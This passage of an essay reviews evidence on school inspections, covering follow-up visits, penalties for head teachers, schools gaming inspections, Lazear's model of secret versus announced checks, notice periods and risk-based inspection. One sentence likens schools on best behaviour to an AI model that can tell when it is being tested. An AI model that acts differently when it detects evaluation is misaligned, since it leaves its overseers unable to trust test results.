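Schools in Madhya Pradesh didn't get two things that English schools got after failing an inspection: public disgrace and a return visit. The plan included return visits, but officials didn't carry them out. Because both were missing, the trial can't show which of the two mattered.

A trial in Tanzania helps separate them. The government had recently turned a punitive school inspection system into a supportive one. Three or four officers spent two or three days at a school, discussed its strengths and weaknesses with staff and sometimes parents, and left recommendations. The officers were supposed to check later that some of the schools had acted on the recommendations, but rarely did because they were under pressure to visit half of all schools by July 2019.

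Ward education officers were better placed to follow up, because each looked after four or five primary schools and visited them regularly. But they and the inspectors worked for different ministries. An inspection report had to pass through two district officials before it reached the ward, and there was a fair chance that it would never get there.

Cilliers and Habyarimana (2021), in *School Governance Reform at Scale*, found a cheap way to address this. They randomly assigned 198 schools, from a nationally representative sample of 397, to be inspected in 2019. For half of those 198, they also sent the ward officer text messages that summarised the main recommendations and asked for regular follow-up. Most officers got three messages over the year, signed as coming from the district office.

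When researchers returned in early 2020, teachers in the schools with the text messages were present 7.9 percentage points more often and taught better when observed. Cilliers and Habyarimana also report a gain of 0.05 standard deviations in Kiswahili but none in mathematics, and no improvement in school management or parents' involvement. These results come from less than a year after most of the inspections. Each of the two inspected groups had only 99 schools, so the exact size of any difference between them is uncertain.

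Still, no school in this trial faced closure or a public fail. Behaviour apparently changed because the district official who regularly visited the school knew what the inspectors had recommended and kept asking about it. One could call this a very mild consequence, since a head would rather not explain repeatedly to the official why nothing has happened.

### Is it the consequences that matter?

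Muralidharan and Singh suspect that incentives explain the contrast between their result and the English and American ones. That is plausible, but England and Madhya Pradesh differ in many other ways. In the Indian schools 47% of pupils were absent on a typical day, and in 2016 only 31% of the state's Grade 5 pupils, who are about ten, could read a Grade 2 text. Two local coordinators looked after about 40 schools. An English head who wants better mathematics results by May has teachers and pupils in school to work with. Even a frightened head in Madhya Pradesh might not have been able to do much, and a government that could not organise the follow-up visits might not have been able to carry out a threat either.

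Better evidence would come from varying the incentives within one country. Muralidharan and Singh cite some, but it concerns bonuses for teachers, not penalties after an inspection. In a trial by Mbiti and colleagues (2019), giving schools money had no effect alone but helped when teachers could also earn a bonus for results. An earlier Indian study by Muralidharan and Sundararaman found that trained teachers in public schools were no more effective than untrained ones unless their pay depended on performance. Both results suggest that help works better when people have a reason to use it. They make it more likely that incentives were part of what Madhya Pradesh lacked, but they don't show that a harsh inspection regime would have supplied them.

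Hamburg fits the theory poorly, because reading scores there appeared to rise by more than in either English study even though there was no public verdict. But that estimate is too uncertain to outweigh the rest of the evidence.

Harsher penalties do not seem to produce larger gains. Hussain's sample includes schools in special measures, which could lose their head teacher and governors, while the schools near the pass mark in Allen and Burgess's study faced little more than bad publicity and another scheduled inspection. Both groups gained about 0.1 standard deviations, though the studies cover different ages and exams, so the match could be a coincidence.

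Of the possible parts of an inspection system, follow-up has the best support. England had it, Madhya Pradesh did not, and Cilliers and Habyarimana came close to adding it at random. A public fail may well help too, but in England it always came with a return visit, so nobody knows what it would do alone. No inspectorate seems to have tried the obvious experiment, which is to give similar schools the same inspection and return visit, then choose at random which verdicts to publish.

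This evidence doesn't show whether inspection is good for a school system as a whole. Hussain's work is the strongest evidence that failing an inspection raises a school's scores. But in 2024 Hussain said there was "very little hard evidence" on whether England's system drives up standards (Rana-Iozzi, 2024, *One-word Ofsted judgements are out, but how effective are school inspections anyway?*). These positions are consistent because the gains were at the small minority of schools that failed.

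### What a bad grade costs the head

Consequences also do harm, and in England much of it falls on the head teacher. *The impact of subjective school ratings on principal compensation and turnover* (Hussain, Scrutinio and Telhaj, 2026) followed the careers of heads at about 1,700 secondary schools that Ofsted inspected between 2006 and 2008. It compared heads whose schools dropped at least one grade with heads whose schools kept the same grade, from three years before the inspection to three years after.

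A downgrade lowered a head's pay by about 2.7% relative to the comparison group, or roughly £2,000 a year on a typical salary of £72,000. Upgrades raised pay by 1.2% on average, which was not statistically significant, although heads who took a school from satisfactory to good did earn about 6% more. The pay figures cover only heads who stayed in state schools, and many did not. In their online appendix, Hussain and colleagues break the effects down by the size of the fall:

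| Grade before | Grade after | Effect on pay | Effect on chance of leaving state schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding | Good | −4% | +11 points |
| Outstanding | Satisfactory | −5% | +12 points |
| Outstanding | Inadequate | −4% | +30 points |
| Good | Satisfactory | −2% | +5 points |
| Good | Inadequate | −8% | +23 points |
| Satisfactory | Inadequate | −6% | +14 points |

The pay effects in the first and third rows are not significant at the usual level, but all the effects on leaving are. Even a fall from outstanding to good made a head 11 percentage points more likely to leave the state system, whether for retirement or another job.

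The inspection probably caused most of the difference in pay and departures between schools that went down a grade and schools whose grade stayed the same, because the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspection and separated afterwards. Weaker exam results may explain some of the difference. In the year before the visit, 56% of pupils at the downgraded schools got five good GCSEs, against 62% at the other schools, and governors might have held back a pay rise because of those results.

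Less senior staff were penalised less. Deputy and assistant heads at downgraded schools earned up to 1% less after three years, and their chance of becoming a head within that time, normally about 7%, fell by up to 2 percentage points. Teachers' pay did not change, but they were 2 to 3 percentage points more likely to have left the school by the third year. Surprisingly, this was also true after an upgrade.

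These consequences create a lopsided risk for heads, though they can be defended as accountability. If a head has let a school decline, the governors ought to know, and perhaps the head ought to go. But Telhaj (2026), in *When Ofsted downgrades schools, headteachers pay the price*, describes the system as high-risk and low-reward and argues that it affects the supply of teachers. A deputy considering a headship at a struggling school can see that a fail would be damaging and that a modest improvement might bring little reward.

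Heads say much the same about the system that replaced the single overall grade. NAHT's *Over half of school leaders say they may quit following ‘new’ Ofsted inspections* reports that 52% of those who answered the union's survey after an inspection were thinking of leaving their post sooner than planned. NAHT is campaigning against the new framework, and people who had a bad inspection are more likely to fill in such a survey, so the true share is probably lower, and the share who go on to leave early is probably lower still.

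The records of actual departures are more informative. Within three years of the inspection, 37% of downgraded schools had a new head, compared with 31% of schools whose grade had not changed. As far as Hussain and colleagues can measure, the downgraded schools did not make stronger appointments. In each group, about 31% of the new heads had already run a school, and the new heads had worked in education for an average of 24 years. A new head may still be a better leader than the old one in ways that don't appear in a staff database.

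## How much of the response is preparation for the inspector?

Headteachers can lose pay, and sometimes their jobs, over a bad grade, so they have good reason to prepare for inspectors. Some of this preparation improves the school, but heads and teachers describe a good deal of it as being for show. Nobody has measured how much of the preparation falls into each group.

Researchers often sort the side effects of inspection into the three groups that de Wolf and Janssens proposed in *Effects and side effects of inspections and accountability in education* (2007). One group, deliberate gaming, covers anything staff do to mislead the inspector. For example, some Dutch schools listed playtime as lessons on the timetable to reach the minimum number of teaching hours. Gaming includes fraud, such as changing pupils' test answers, and window dressing, in which a school makes itself look better without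 improving.

Schools can narrow their teaching without intending to deceive inspectors. If inspectors look mainly at mathematics and literacy, a primary school will tend to spend more time on those subjects and less on history or music. Teachers may also stop trying new methods because these earn no credit under the inspectors' criteria.

The remaining harms are mostly stress and extra work. *Side effects of school inspection* (Ehren, Jones and Perryman, 2016) reviews 49 studies, 33 of them English. Many of the English studies describe intense anxiety before and during the visit, and staff often took sick leave afterwards, particularly at schools in special measures.

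### What heads in seven countries admitted

Jones and colleagues surveyed heads in seven countries to find out how common these side effects are. They asked heads who had been through an inspection whether they agreed with five statements, and 1,122 responded to all five. The table gives the percentage who agreed or strongly agreed, with countries listed from most to least pressure.

| | Inspection narrowed our curriculum and teaching | Inspection refocused them | I discourage new methods that don't fit the criteria | Our latest data flattered the school | Preparation is mainly paperwork |
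|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 40 | 60 | 9 | 10 | 46 |
| Netherlands | 51 | 65 | 15 | 15 | 52 |
| Sweden | 9 | 32 | 12 | 2 | 79 |
| Ireland | 12 | 34 | 4 | 14 | 37 |
| Czech Republic | 19 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 84 |
| Switzerland | 5 | 10 | 34 | 8 | 70 |
| Austria (Styria) | 2 | 10 | 4 | 7 | 46 |
| All | 15 | 31 | 10 | 7 | 58 |

About half the heads in the two high-pressure systems reported narrowing, compared with 5% or fewer in the two low-pressure ones. (The Czech figure of 19% can't be right. Jones and colleagues give the average Czech answer as 1.67 out of 5, with too small a spread for so many heads to have agreed. The 19 and the 7 beside it have probably changed places.)

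Refocusing also rose with pressure, but it is less clearly harmful. A school whose inspectors find weak mathematics teaching should refocus on mathematics, and the survey question doesn't distinguish this from dropping art.

The other three side effects showed no clear link with pressure. Heads were most likely to discourage new methods in Switzerland, where inspection is gentle. Paperwork dominated preparation most in the Czech Republic, where inspectors mainly check that schools comply with regulations, and in Sweden. Easing the pressure might therefore protect the curriculum without cutting much paperwork. Only 7% of heads said that their latest data made the school look better than it was. The true figure is probably higher, because some heads would not admit this to a researcher.

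Response rates varied widely. In Styria, the one Austrian state in the survey, 68% of primary heads and 77% of secondary heads replied. Just under half replied in Sweden and about 40% in the Czech Republic. The rates were lower in England, at 13% for primary schools and 16% for secondary schools, and lowest among Irish primary schools and Dutch secondary schools, at 4%. The Dutch percentages in the table come from only 46 heads.

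The two countries with the most pressure had poor response rates. If heads who resented inspection were more likely to reply, the survey would exaggerate the link between pressure and narrowing. Jones and colleagues found that the English schools that replied resembled those that didn't on exam results, inspection grades and several other measures, but this doesn't show whether the heads who replied resented inspection more.

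Jones and colleagues also tested whether heads were honest, by asking English and Dutch teachers whether their head discouraged new methods. The head's and teacher's answers were within one point of each other on the five-point scale in 80% of cases. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most English heads chose 1, 2 or 3, so a head and a teacher from different schools would often have been within a point of each other too.

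A bigger problem is that the high-pressure countries also rely heavily on test results. English schools appear in published league tables, and the Dutch inspectorate uses test scores to choose which schools to visit. Jones and colleagues count such tests and tables as part of the inspection system, so their survey can't show how much of the narrowing would remain if inspectors came but nobody published the scores. They cite an earlier comparison by Wiggins and Tymms (2002), in which English primary schools reported more narrowing than Scottish ones, whose results were not public. League tables may therefore cause some of the narrowing that heads attribute to inspectors.

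Teachers gave a milder account than heads. Ehren and Jones asked teachers in England and the Netherlands whether they drilled pupils with old tests, coached them in exam technique or planned lessons around the previous year's paper. Ehren and colleagues report that the average answer to every question was on the "disagree" side. Teachers may be reluctant to admit to drilling, but a school can also narrow its timetable without any teacher drilling pupils, so both accounts may be true.

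### Pressure goes with improvement as well

*Does accountability pressure through school inspections promote school improvement?* (Altrichter and Kemethofer, 2015) used the same survey to compare heads who felt pressure to do well on the inspection standards with heads who did not. About 96% of English heads felt this pressure, compared with 31% of Austrian heads.

Heads under pressure reported more work to improve self-evaluation (0.44 standard deviations higher), more cooperation between teachers (0.40) and more involvement of teachers in decisions (0.24). They also reported discouraging new methods more (0.45) and narrowing the curriculum more (1.07).

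On these figures, pressure seems to be associated with narrowing more than twice as strongly as with any kind of improvement. But the comparison may not be fair, because the side-effect results include only 276 heads under pressure, while the improvement results include about 700. The smaller number is close to the number of heads who *strongly* agreed that they felt pressure. If the side-effect results counted only those heads as under pressure, the gap in narrowing would look larger.

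The heads' answers may also be biased, though not all in the same direction. Altrichter and Kemethofer warn that heads under pressure may feel they have to report a lot of improvement work. Heads are under no similar pressure to admit narrowing the curriculum, so their reports of narrowing are somewhat more believable. But a head who simply dislikes inspection may complain about both the pressure and the narrowing.

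Heads under pressure were much more likely to say that inspection had made clear what was expected of them, by 0.92 standard deviations. They were no more likely to accept the inspectors' feedback, and English heads accepted it slightly less than Swedish and Austrian ones. This suggests that a high-pressure system influences schools mainly through its published criteria, which heads study in advance, and less through inspectors' feedback to each school. If so, mistakes in the criteria are serious, because schools everywhere will work towards them.

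The design of the system may matter too. In *Comparing effects and side effects of different school inspection systems across Europe* (Ehren, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2015), school heads reported the most improvement where inspectorates made extra visits to selected schools, looked at results as well as teaching, and published a report on each school. The extra visits were also associated with more narrowing and less experimenting. This is further evidence that the benefits and harms occur together, but it again relies on what heads say about themselves.

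### The school that inspectors see

In older English surveys, researchers asked more directly whether inspectors saw schools as they normally were. In one survey (Fitz-Gibbon and Stephenson-Forster, 1999), 81% of heads said that inspectors had not. In another (Brimblecombe and colleagues, 1996), a third of teachers suggested that the inspector had not seen a typical lesson.

These answers don't necessarily mean that the inspectors saw something better than usual. Other studies in the review by Ehren and colleagues found that teachers prepared more thoroughly for an observed lesson but also played safe, talking more and giving pupils fewer chances to get out of control. An inspector who saw only such lessons could wrongly conclude that the school's teaching was dull.

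Perryman's study of a secondary school called Northgate shows how far preparation can go. Northgate had escaped special measures, and inspectors were due back within two years, with eight weeks' notice. The school set aside a training day for writing lesson plans, which every teacher had to write in the same format. Inspectors had asked for samples of work from pupils of high, middle and low ability, so staff looked for low achievers whose work wasn't too weak. A governor with Ofsted experience advised senior staff to mention weaknesses in the self-evaluation only alongside plans to fix them.

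The school rehearsed its morning staff meeting. On the day, with 13 inspectors in the room, staff announced football scores, a cricket award and a trip to the Globe Theatre. Their colleagues had heard most of this the previous Thursday. About 20 of the most troublesome pupils spent the week elsewhere, some at an outdoor activity centre.

One school can't show how common any of this is, and a school so recently out of special measures had more to fear than most. Teacher Tapp's *Ofsted Inspections, GCSE Maths and Academies* (January 2024) gives a rough idea from a poll of teachers in England. In the poll, 15% said they had worked in a school where children were sent off-site or kept at home during an inspection, down from 22% in 2018. About 8% said they had taken over another class as its main teacher during an inspection.

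These experiences span whole careers, so the share of inspections with missing pupils could be well below 15%. But most teachers wouldn't know why a particular child was away. When newspapers reported such tricks in 2012, Ofsted replied that its inspectors had heard of only a handful of possible cases in over 5,500 inspections the year before. That is weak reassurance, because inspectors wouldn't notice a trick that worked, and staff who report one may be reporting their own employer.

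### Practice inspections and new documents

Many preparations are less devious than Northgate's but take more time. Some schools hold practice inspections, which English teachers call "mocksteds". A senior colleague or a paid consultant plays the inspector, watches lessons, questions staff and gives a verdict. Tes reported that consultants could charge up to £800 a day, and that Ofsted was about to ban its own inspectors from doing this work on the side.

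Ofsted has told schools to stop holding practice inspections. In March 2022 its chief inspector, Amanda Spielman, called them a waste of precious time, according to Education Business' *Don't overload staff with Ofsted preparatory work* (2022). The teachers' unions agree, and NEU's *Ofsted and mock inspections* warns that practice inspections often reproduce the stress of real ones. UCU, a union for college and university staff, also doubts that they are reliable or valid.

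Heads might understandably ignore this advice, because £800 of the school's money may seem a reasonable precaution given how much a downgrade can harm them. A practice inspection could also do some good if it found weak teaching and the school then dealt with it. There seem to be no good figures on how many schools hold practice inspections or what pupils gain from them.

Teacher Tapp's *Ofsted workload, PPA cover PLUS interview questions that cross a line* reported in June 2026 that 60% of teachers said their school had created documents or changed how it operated because of England's new inspection framework. A quarter of the teachers at those schools thought it was too early to judge the effect. Of the rest, 69% saw no effect, 23% saw a positive one and 9% a negative one.

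Together, these figures mean that about three in ten English teachers had seen their school respond to the framework and thought the response achieved nothing. This may be the closest we have to a direct measure of how much preparation is wasted, though it is a share of teachers, not of hours. Some of the changes may also work slowly or help in ways that a classroom teacher doesn't notice.

Ofsted's own 2019 research on teachers' wellbeing found that staff worked very long hours to satisfy a perceived "evidence culture", Schools Week reported. It also found that schools set priorities by what they thought Ofsted wanted and neglected what pupils needed. The problem is partly rumour, which can lead a school to waste a lot of time on a document that no inspector has ever asked for.

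### What it costs the staff

Teachers find the prospect of inspection stressful. When Ofsted (2017) asked teachers how they felt about an inspection of their school, 76% chose "highly stressful for everyone", while 14% were slightly stressed but thought inspection necessary. The wording may have inflated the first figure, since a calm teacher with anxious colleagues might also have chosen that answer.

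The strain can last much longer than the visit. Felstead, Green and Huxley (2023), in *Working in Schools*, found that teachers who expected an inspection within a year worked more intensely than those who did not, had less control over their work and were more likely to say that they always came home exhausted. The data came from an online quiz taken by 6,841 school staff and a survey with 15,584 responses from members of the National Education Union, according to WISERD's *Job quality is worse for teachers who are expecting an Ofsted inspection*.

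However, the union that commissioned the study is campaigning to abolish Ofsted, and members unhappy about inspection may have been more likely to respond. Schools with poor grades also tend to get more frequent visits. Their teachers would be more likely to expect an inspection and might have harder jobs anyway, so the comparison probably overstates the effect of waiting for one.

The most serious accounts come from a parliamentary inquiry that followed the death of Ruth Perry, a head teacher, in 2023. The coroner found that an Ofsted inspection had contributed to her suicide. Nottingham Trent University (2026) analysed more than 230 submissions to the inquiry, in which teachers described panic attacks, collapses and, in some cases, self-harm. About 98% of the submissions criticised Ofsted, but people with a bad experience are much more likely to write to an inquiry, so this percentage can't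 be applied to teachers in general. The submissions do show that the harm to some people is severe, which an average would hide.

Whether heads say inspection is worth the trouble depends a good deal on who asks them. Tes reported that in an older survey by the National Union of Teachers, fewer than one in ten of 1,250 heads and deputies thought the final report justified the time and stress of preparing. The Independent reported that one head told the union staff had needed eight months to get back to normal. But in Ofsted's *School leaders views on the impact of inspection*, 81% of leaders said that inspection had helped them improve by accurately analysing their strengths and weaknesses. The surveys asked different questions, and a head could think both that the analysis was useful and that it didn't justify the disruption.

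### When preparation is improvement

Some preparation is useful to the school and should not be counted as waste. If a head spends the month before a visit watching lessons and helping the weakest teachers, the pupils benefit whatever the motive. The Flemish schools described earlier seem to have done much of their useful thinking before the inspectors arrived.

Researchers who study exams have faced a similar problem. Ehren and colleagues describe a scheme by Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001) that sorts teachers' responses to important tests by their likely effect on learning. Teaching for more hours or covering more material should help. Cheating and keeping weak pupils away from the test should not. Coaching and moving time to tested topics could go either way, because a pupil learns some mathematics by practising fractions but mostly learns about the test by practising the usual layout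 of the fractions question. The scheme is plausible but hypothetical, because nobody has traced how each response affects what pupils learn.

A workable test for inspections is whether a change lasts after the inspector leaves and whether it affects anything the inspector did not examine. The 20 pupils Northgate sent away came back the following week, so their absence fails the first part. Suppose a school starts having senior staff observe every teacher once a term. If the observations are still happening two years later, and pupils also read better on a test that neither the school nor the inspectors normally use, the school has improved, even if it started the observations only because it feared a bad grade.

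Both parts of the test are necessary, because a useless change can last for years. For example, teachers may keep using a lesson-plan format that their school invented for an inspection long ago. Jeffrey and Woods (1998), whom Ehren and colleagues cite, argue that schools keep performing the inspectors' idea of a good school between visits until the performance becomes their normal way of working. This is what inspection is meant to achieve if the inspectors are right about what makes a school good, but otherwise the school has permanently adopted their mistake.

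The second part needs care because a real improvement can be narrow. Better mathematics teaching for ten-year-olds at Brambleside would have been worth having even if it did nothing for the four-year-olds. A fairer test is whether the pupils can also do the mathematics in a form nobody prepared them for, and whether other subjects got worse. Hussain's evidence on English schools that failed their inspections partly meets this test, since some of the gain lasted, but it covers only mathematics and English.

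A sincere change can also fade if the head who introduced it leaves or the money runs out. So one school that slips back proves little, but if most schools drop the same practice within months of a visit, they probably adopted it for the visit.

Inspectors can't apply this test during the inspection itself, because everyone is on their best behaviour. The useful evidence comes from times when nothing seems to depend on the result, as it does with an AI model that can tell when someone is testing it. An inspectorate would have to return to some schools after settling the grade, or send researchers, and look at something that wasn't on the original list.

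## Should inspections be announced, and how often should they happen?

Schools rehearse meetings and send difficult pupils away because they know when inspectors are coming and roughly what they will look at. Unannounced visits and a secret checklist would make this harder. But if inspectors are few and penalties are mild, schools that don't know what will be checked may fix nothing and risk being caught, whereas telling them will at least get those things fixed.

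### Forty areas and eight checks

In *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004 working paper, final version 2006), the economist Edward Lazear worked out when secrecy helps. He starts with police who can patrol only a few miles of road. If they hide, drivers may decide that the risk is small and speed everywhere. If they announce where they are, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else.

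The same reasoning applies to inspection. Suppose an organisation has Z areas of practice, such as record-keeping and staff training, and an inspector has time to check G of them. Neglecting an area saves the organisation V, in money or effort. If the inspector catches the neglect, the organisation loses K.

If the inspector chooses areas at random and in secret, the chance of a check on any one area is G/Z. The expected penalty for neglecting it is K × G/Z, and the organisation will keep the area in order only if that exceeds V. All the areas are alike in this model, so the organisation keeps all of them in order or none. If the inspector announces the G areas in advance, the organisation keeps those in order if K exceeds V, and neglects the rest because nobody will inspect them.

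With 40 areas and 8 checks, each area has a one in five chance of a check:

| Penalty (K) | Expected penalty if checks are secret | Areas in order if secret | Areas in order if announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3V | 0.6V | 0 | 8 |
| 6V | 1.2V | 40 | 8 |

Secrecy is the better policy once K exceeds 5V. An inspectorate that can't raise the penalty could carry out more checks instead. At K = 3V, it needs more than VZ/K, or 13.3, so 14 secret checks would keep all 40 areas in order, but secrecy would achieve nothing with only 13.

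The inspector can also announce a list of areas and check only some of them. Lazear gives the example of the California Highway Patrol, which announced that on the July 4 weekend of 2004 it would look for drunk drivers on the 250 miles of Interstate 80 between San Francisco and Nevada. Drivers did not know where along that stretch the officers would be.

If the pool has P areas, the expected penalty for neglecting one of them is K × G/P. With K = 3V and 8 checks, the expected penalty is 24V/P, which exceeds V if the pool has 23 areas or fewer. The inspector can therefore get 23 areas in order, almost three times as many as by naming eight. But with a pool of 25 the organisation would neglect everything, so an inspector who is unsure of K and V should choose a smaller pool. For example, a pool of 15 would still work if K were only 2V.

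Some areas take much more effort to keep in order than others. Lazear considers an exam with 10 questions on 100 possible items, where the effort of learning an item ranges from 0 to 1 and the penalty for not knowing an answer is 0.5. If the questions are secret, the expected penalty is only 0.05 per item, so pupils learn only the very easiest items. When most items are easy, they still learn about 10, compared with 7 or 8 if the teacher announces the questions. When most items are hard, they learn almost nothing if the questions are secret and 2 or 3 items if they are announced.

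This suggests that inspectors should make surprise checks on duties that take little effort and announce their checks on those that take a lot. Keeping a fire door clear is easy, so even a small risk of a penalty may be enough to make a school do it. Retraining the mathematics department takes a year, and a head may put it off unless they know an inspector will ask about it.

### What the model leaves out

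Lazear assumes that a check always finds neglect. If inspectors notice only half of what is wrong, the expected penalty under secrecy at K = 6V falls from 1.2V to 0.6V, and the organisation looks after none of the 40 areas. If eight areas were announced, it would still look after those, because the expected penalty for neglecting each would be 3V. Secrecy therefore depends more on having good inspectors than announcing the areas does.

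The formula also assumes that the organisation knows the penalty. A head teacher can't know whether a bad grade will lead to an awkward governors' meeting or end their career, and a cautious one will assume the worst, so secrecy works better than the formula implies.

On the other hand, a severe penalty makes secrets harder to keep because, as Lazear points out, people try harder to discover what will be on a test when more depends on it. In the basic model, an inspectorate can make secrecy work by raising the penalty, K. But in England, high stakes also created a market for consultants who charged £800 a day and could tell headteachers what inspectors look for.

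The all-or-nothing result is artificial too. Most teachers would teach reasonably well even if nobody ever checked. Lazear allows for this by assuming that people would choose to do some of the work anyway, and finds that the case for a broad, unpredictable check is stronger when staff are well motivated. Areas of practice are also connected. A head who runs staff training well probably keeps decent records, so a few secret checks can reveal a good deal about the areas that weren't checked.

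### Exams and speed traps

American exams offer some evidence that people respond to predictable checks as Lazear expects. Jennings and Bearak (2014) studied state tests that covered some parts of the official standards year after year and others rarely. Pupils did better on the standards that were tested often. Teachers probably concentrated on those standards, though this may have been partly because they thought them more important.

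Lazear describes earlier work by Koretz and colleagues (1991) on pupils who switch from one test to another covering the same kind of material. Their scores are low at first and rise over the following years. When the pupils then take the old test again, they do worse than before the switch. So part of the rise seems to come from swapping one set of topics for another. Koretz gives the example of a test that always asks about regular polygons and never about irregular ones, though irregular ones are no harder to test.

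These studies show that people neglect what they don't expect anyone to check, but not that pupils would have learned more if the test had been unpredictable. In Lazear's model, that depends on the stakes and on how hard the material is.

Police have come closer to testing the effect of the warning itself. In *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) imagine 100 people, of whom 50 would never commit a crime and 50 would unless they were certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, everyone has a 50% chance of being checked, and all 50 potential offenders go ahead. If the police announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes (half the population) and nobody else, only the 25 potential offenders without brown eyes go ahead. This works even though eye colour has nothing to do with honesty, because certainty deters people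 whom an even chance does not.

An inspectorate could do something similar by choosing schools at random each year and telling them that inspectors will definitely come. The method fails if people can move between the groups, as drivers can by taking another road. For example, a chain of schools could lend its best teachers to whichever of its schools was chosen.

Eeckhout and colleagues apply the theory to speed checks in the Belgian province of East Flanders, where the police announced which stretches of road they would monitor and roughly when. The checks rotated fairly mechanically, so the announced stretches were not simply the ones with the worst drivers. Eeckhout and colleagues could therefore estimate the deterrent effect by comparing speeding on announced stretches with speeding elsewhere. The records run from 2000 to 2003 and cover 6.5 million cars and 206,146 tickets. They conclude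 that the value of the lives saved by a little more enforcement would be close to the cost of that enforcement. School inspectorates rarely vary the threat of a visit in such a regular way.

### From two terms to an afternoon

Lazear's reasoning also applies to the date of a visit. A school that knows the date can behave well that day and slack for the rest of the year. If inspectors come unannounced for two days every four years, they see about 2 of 760 school days. To deter slacking on any particular day, the penalty for getting caught would have to be about 380 times what the school gains from slacking that day. Losing the job might well be a large enough penalty for a head teacher, but mild criticism in a report would not.

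However, the amount of notice a school gets before an inspection matters only for things the school can change in that time. A day is long enough to send a disruptive class on a trip, and eight weeks is long enough to rewrite every lesson plan, but neither is long enough to turn poor mathematics teaching into good teaching.

England has cut the notice it gives schools before inspections several times. Schools had two terms' notice in the 1990s, until the government reduced it to between six and ten weeks, according to Hansard (1999), the record of parliamentary debates. The Conversation's *No-notice school inspections take teachers out of class and into paperwork* reports that under the longer notice periods some schools suspended unruly children before the visit, or gave disruptive classes to supply teachers, whom inspectors were less likely to observe. David Bell, then chief inspector,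 told The Independent that inspectors occasionally seemed to be watching "a performance rather than a lesson".

Ofsted moved to about two working days' notice in 2005. In the autumn 2004 pilot, 94% of schools thought the notice was about right, according to Tes' *Short, sharp and painless*. Unannounced visits were much less popular with schools. Tes' *No-notice visits to get trial run* reports that over three-quarters of heads opposed them in a 2008 consultation, and that teachers complained they were impractical and showed a lack of trust. About two-thirds of parents favoured them, according to Ofsted research published in 2009 and reported by Tes.

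In 2012, Ofsted proposed inspecting schools without notice but dropped the plan because headteachers objected. Ofsted's *Changes to education inspections announced* explains that inspectors would instead phone schools the afternoon before, which would let headteachers tell parents and governors.

Two years later, allegations of Islamic extremism in some Birmingham schools revived the idea. Inspectors visited 35 schools without notice in September and October 2014, and The Key's *Is Ofsted continuing with no-notice inspections?* reports that 23 of them were downgraded. Tes' *Ofsted launches wave of no-notice school inspections* explains that some of the schools were already due an inspection and others were chosen because of recent concerns. Many of them might have gone down a grade even with a month's warning, so the downgrades aren't strong evidence that notice had been hiding problems.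 The chief inspector, Michael Wilshaw, decided against making unannounced visits routine, as he told the education secretary in *Advice note from Her Majesty's Chief Inspector, Sir Michael Wilshaw* (2014).

Comparing grades before and after a change in notice doesn't show much about the effect of notice, because other things can change at the same time. In 2005, for example, Ofsted also made visits shorter and more frequent and gave schools' self-evaluations a bigger role. A fair test would take schools already due an inspection and randomly choose which ones got advance notice. Even then, lower grades at the schools without notice could mean that inspectors had seen the school as it usually is, or that the head was away and staff couldn't find the files. Researchers would need to check which set of grades better predicted something the school couldn't stage, such as pupils' results the following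 year.

Sweden has gone further than England. Its inspectorate used to give schools roughly three weeks' notice, but Norgren reports that it now has a directive to arrive unannounced. Swedish inspectors look mainly for breaches of the law. A school can correct some of these in three weeks, such as by writing a missing policy, so surprise may matter more there than for an inspectorate that judges teaching.

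Short notice also creates less surprise if schools can predict the year of their inspection. As of 2023, English schools with one of the top two grades could usually expect inspectors within five years, and weaker schools within about two and a half (Freedman, 2023, *How could Ofsted and the Department for Education reform school inspections*). A head at a school with a five-year cycle can therefore relax just after an inspection and expects a call any week by the fifth year.

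An inspectorate could instead give every school a one in five chance of a visit each year. The number of visits would be the same, and no head could relax completely. But about one school in nine would go ten years without a visit, so the inspectorate would have to set a maximum gap between visits.

### Every school, or the worrying ones?

Many inspectorates now use risk-based inspection, in which they decide which schools to visit based on warning signs such as falling test scores or complaints.

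A made-up example shows the attraction of targeting inspections. Suppose that 60 of a country's 1,000 schools are seriously weak and that inspectors can make 250 visits a year. On a fixed four-year cycle, they find about 15 of the weak schools each year and all 60 within four years. If they instead use warning signs to choose 250 schools, and those include 42 of the weak ones, they can find those 42 in the first year. The other 18 have data that look good, and inspectors may never visit them.

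Schools also learn what the warning signs are. If low test scores trigger a visit, a head can keep inspectors away by improving only the scores. Risk-based inspection is therefore rather like an announced check on the data, and it similarly tempts schools to neglect everything else.

Sweden has increasingly used risk to choose which schools to inspect. According to Norgren, its inspectorate visited all schools between 2009 and 2014, chose schools that looked risky from 2015 to 2018, and then concentrated on the most problematic 5%. Norgren's estimates cover only visits in 2017 and early 2018, so they can't show which schedule worked best.

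The Dutch inspectorate uses test scores to choose which schools to visit, and it also inspects the boards that run them. Freedman says the Netherlands has the largest differences between schools of any OECD country. This is weak evidence against the Dutch approach, because the Netherlands sorts children into different kinds of secondary school by attainment at about age 12, which would produce large differences under any inspectorate.

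One sensible compromise is to choose most schools by risk and a few at random. In the example, if inspectors set aside 50 of the 250 visits for a lottery among the 750 schools without warning signs, each would have a 1 in 15 chance of a visit every year. The results would also help inspectors estimate how many weak schools the warning signs miss. The Dutch lottery around 2000 had a similar purpose.

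### The schools that England left alone

From May 2012 to November 2020, England exempted primary and secondary schools rated outstanding from routine inspection, which went much further than using warning signs to set priorities. The government wanted to spare these schools a burden and give them more freedom. Ofsted could still visit if it had concerns or if a school changed significantly, and in 2018/19 it inspected 11% of the exempt schools.

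Ofsted's *A return to inspection* (2022) reports that about 3,900 schools were outstanding when the exemption began. By the time it ended, about 1,900 of them had lost the grade, usually after a visit prompted by a risk assessment. Another 570 had kept it after an inspection, and the other 1,400 had kept it without being inspected. When the exemption ended, 43% of the schools it then covered had not had a full inspection for at least ten years.

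A minister told parliament that about 90% of those who answered a consultation agreed with ending the exemption from inspection, according to Parallel Parliament's *Draft Education (Exemption from School and Further Education Institutions Inspections) (England) (Amendment)* (2020). Covid-19 then delayed routine visits until September 2021.

In the first year back, inspectors graded 371 previously exempt schools, which had last been inspected 13 years earlier on average. Only 17% were still outstanding, while 62% were good and 21% got one of the bottom two grades, "requires improvement" (which had replaced "satisfactory" in 2012) or inadequate. Among primary schools, 21% of the formerly outstanding ones got one of those two grades, compared with 10% of all primary schools in England at their latest inspection. Among secondary schools the shares were about the same.

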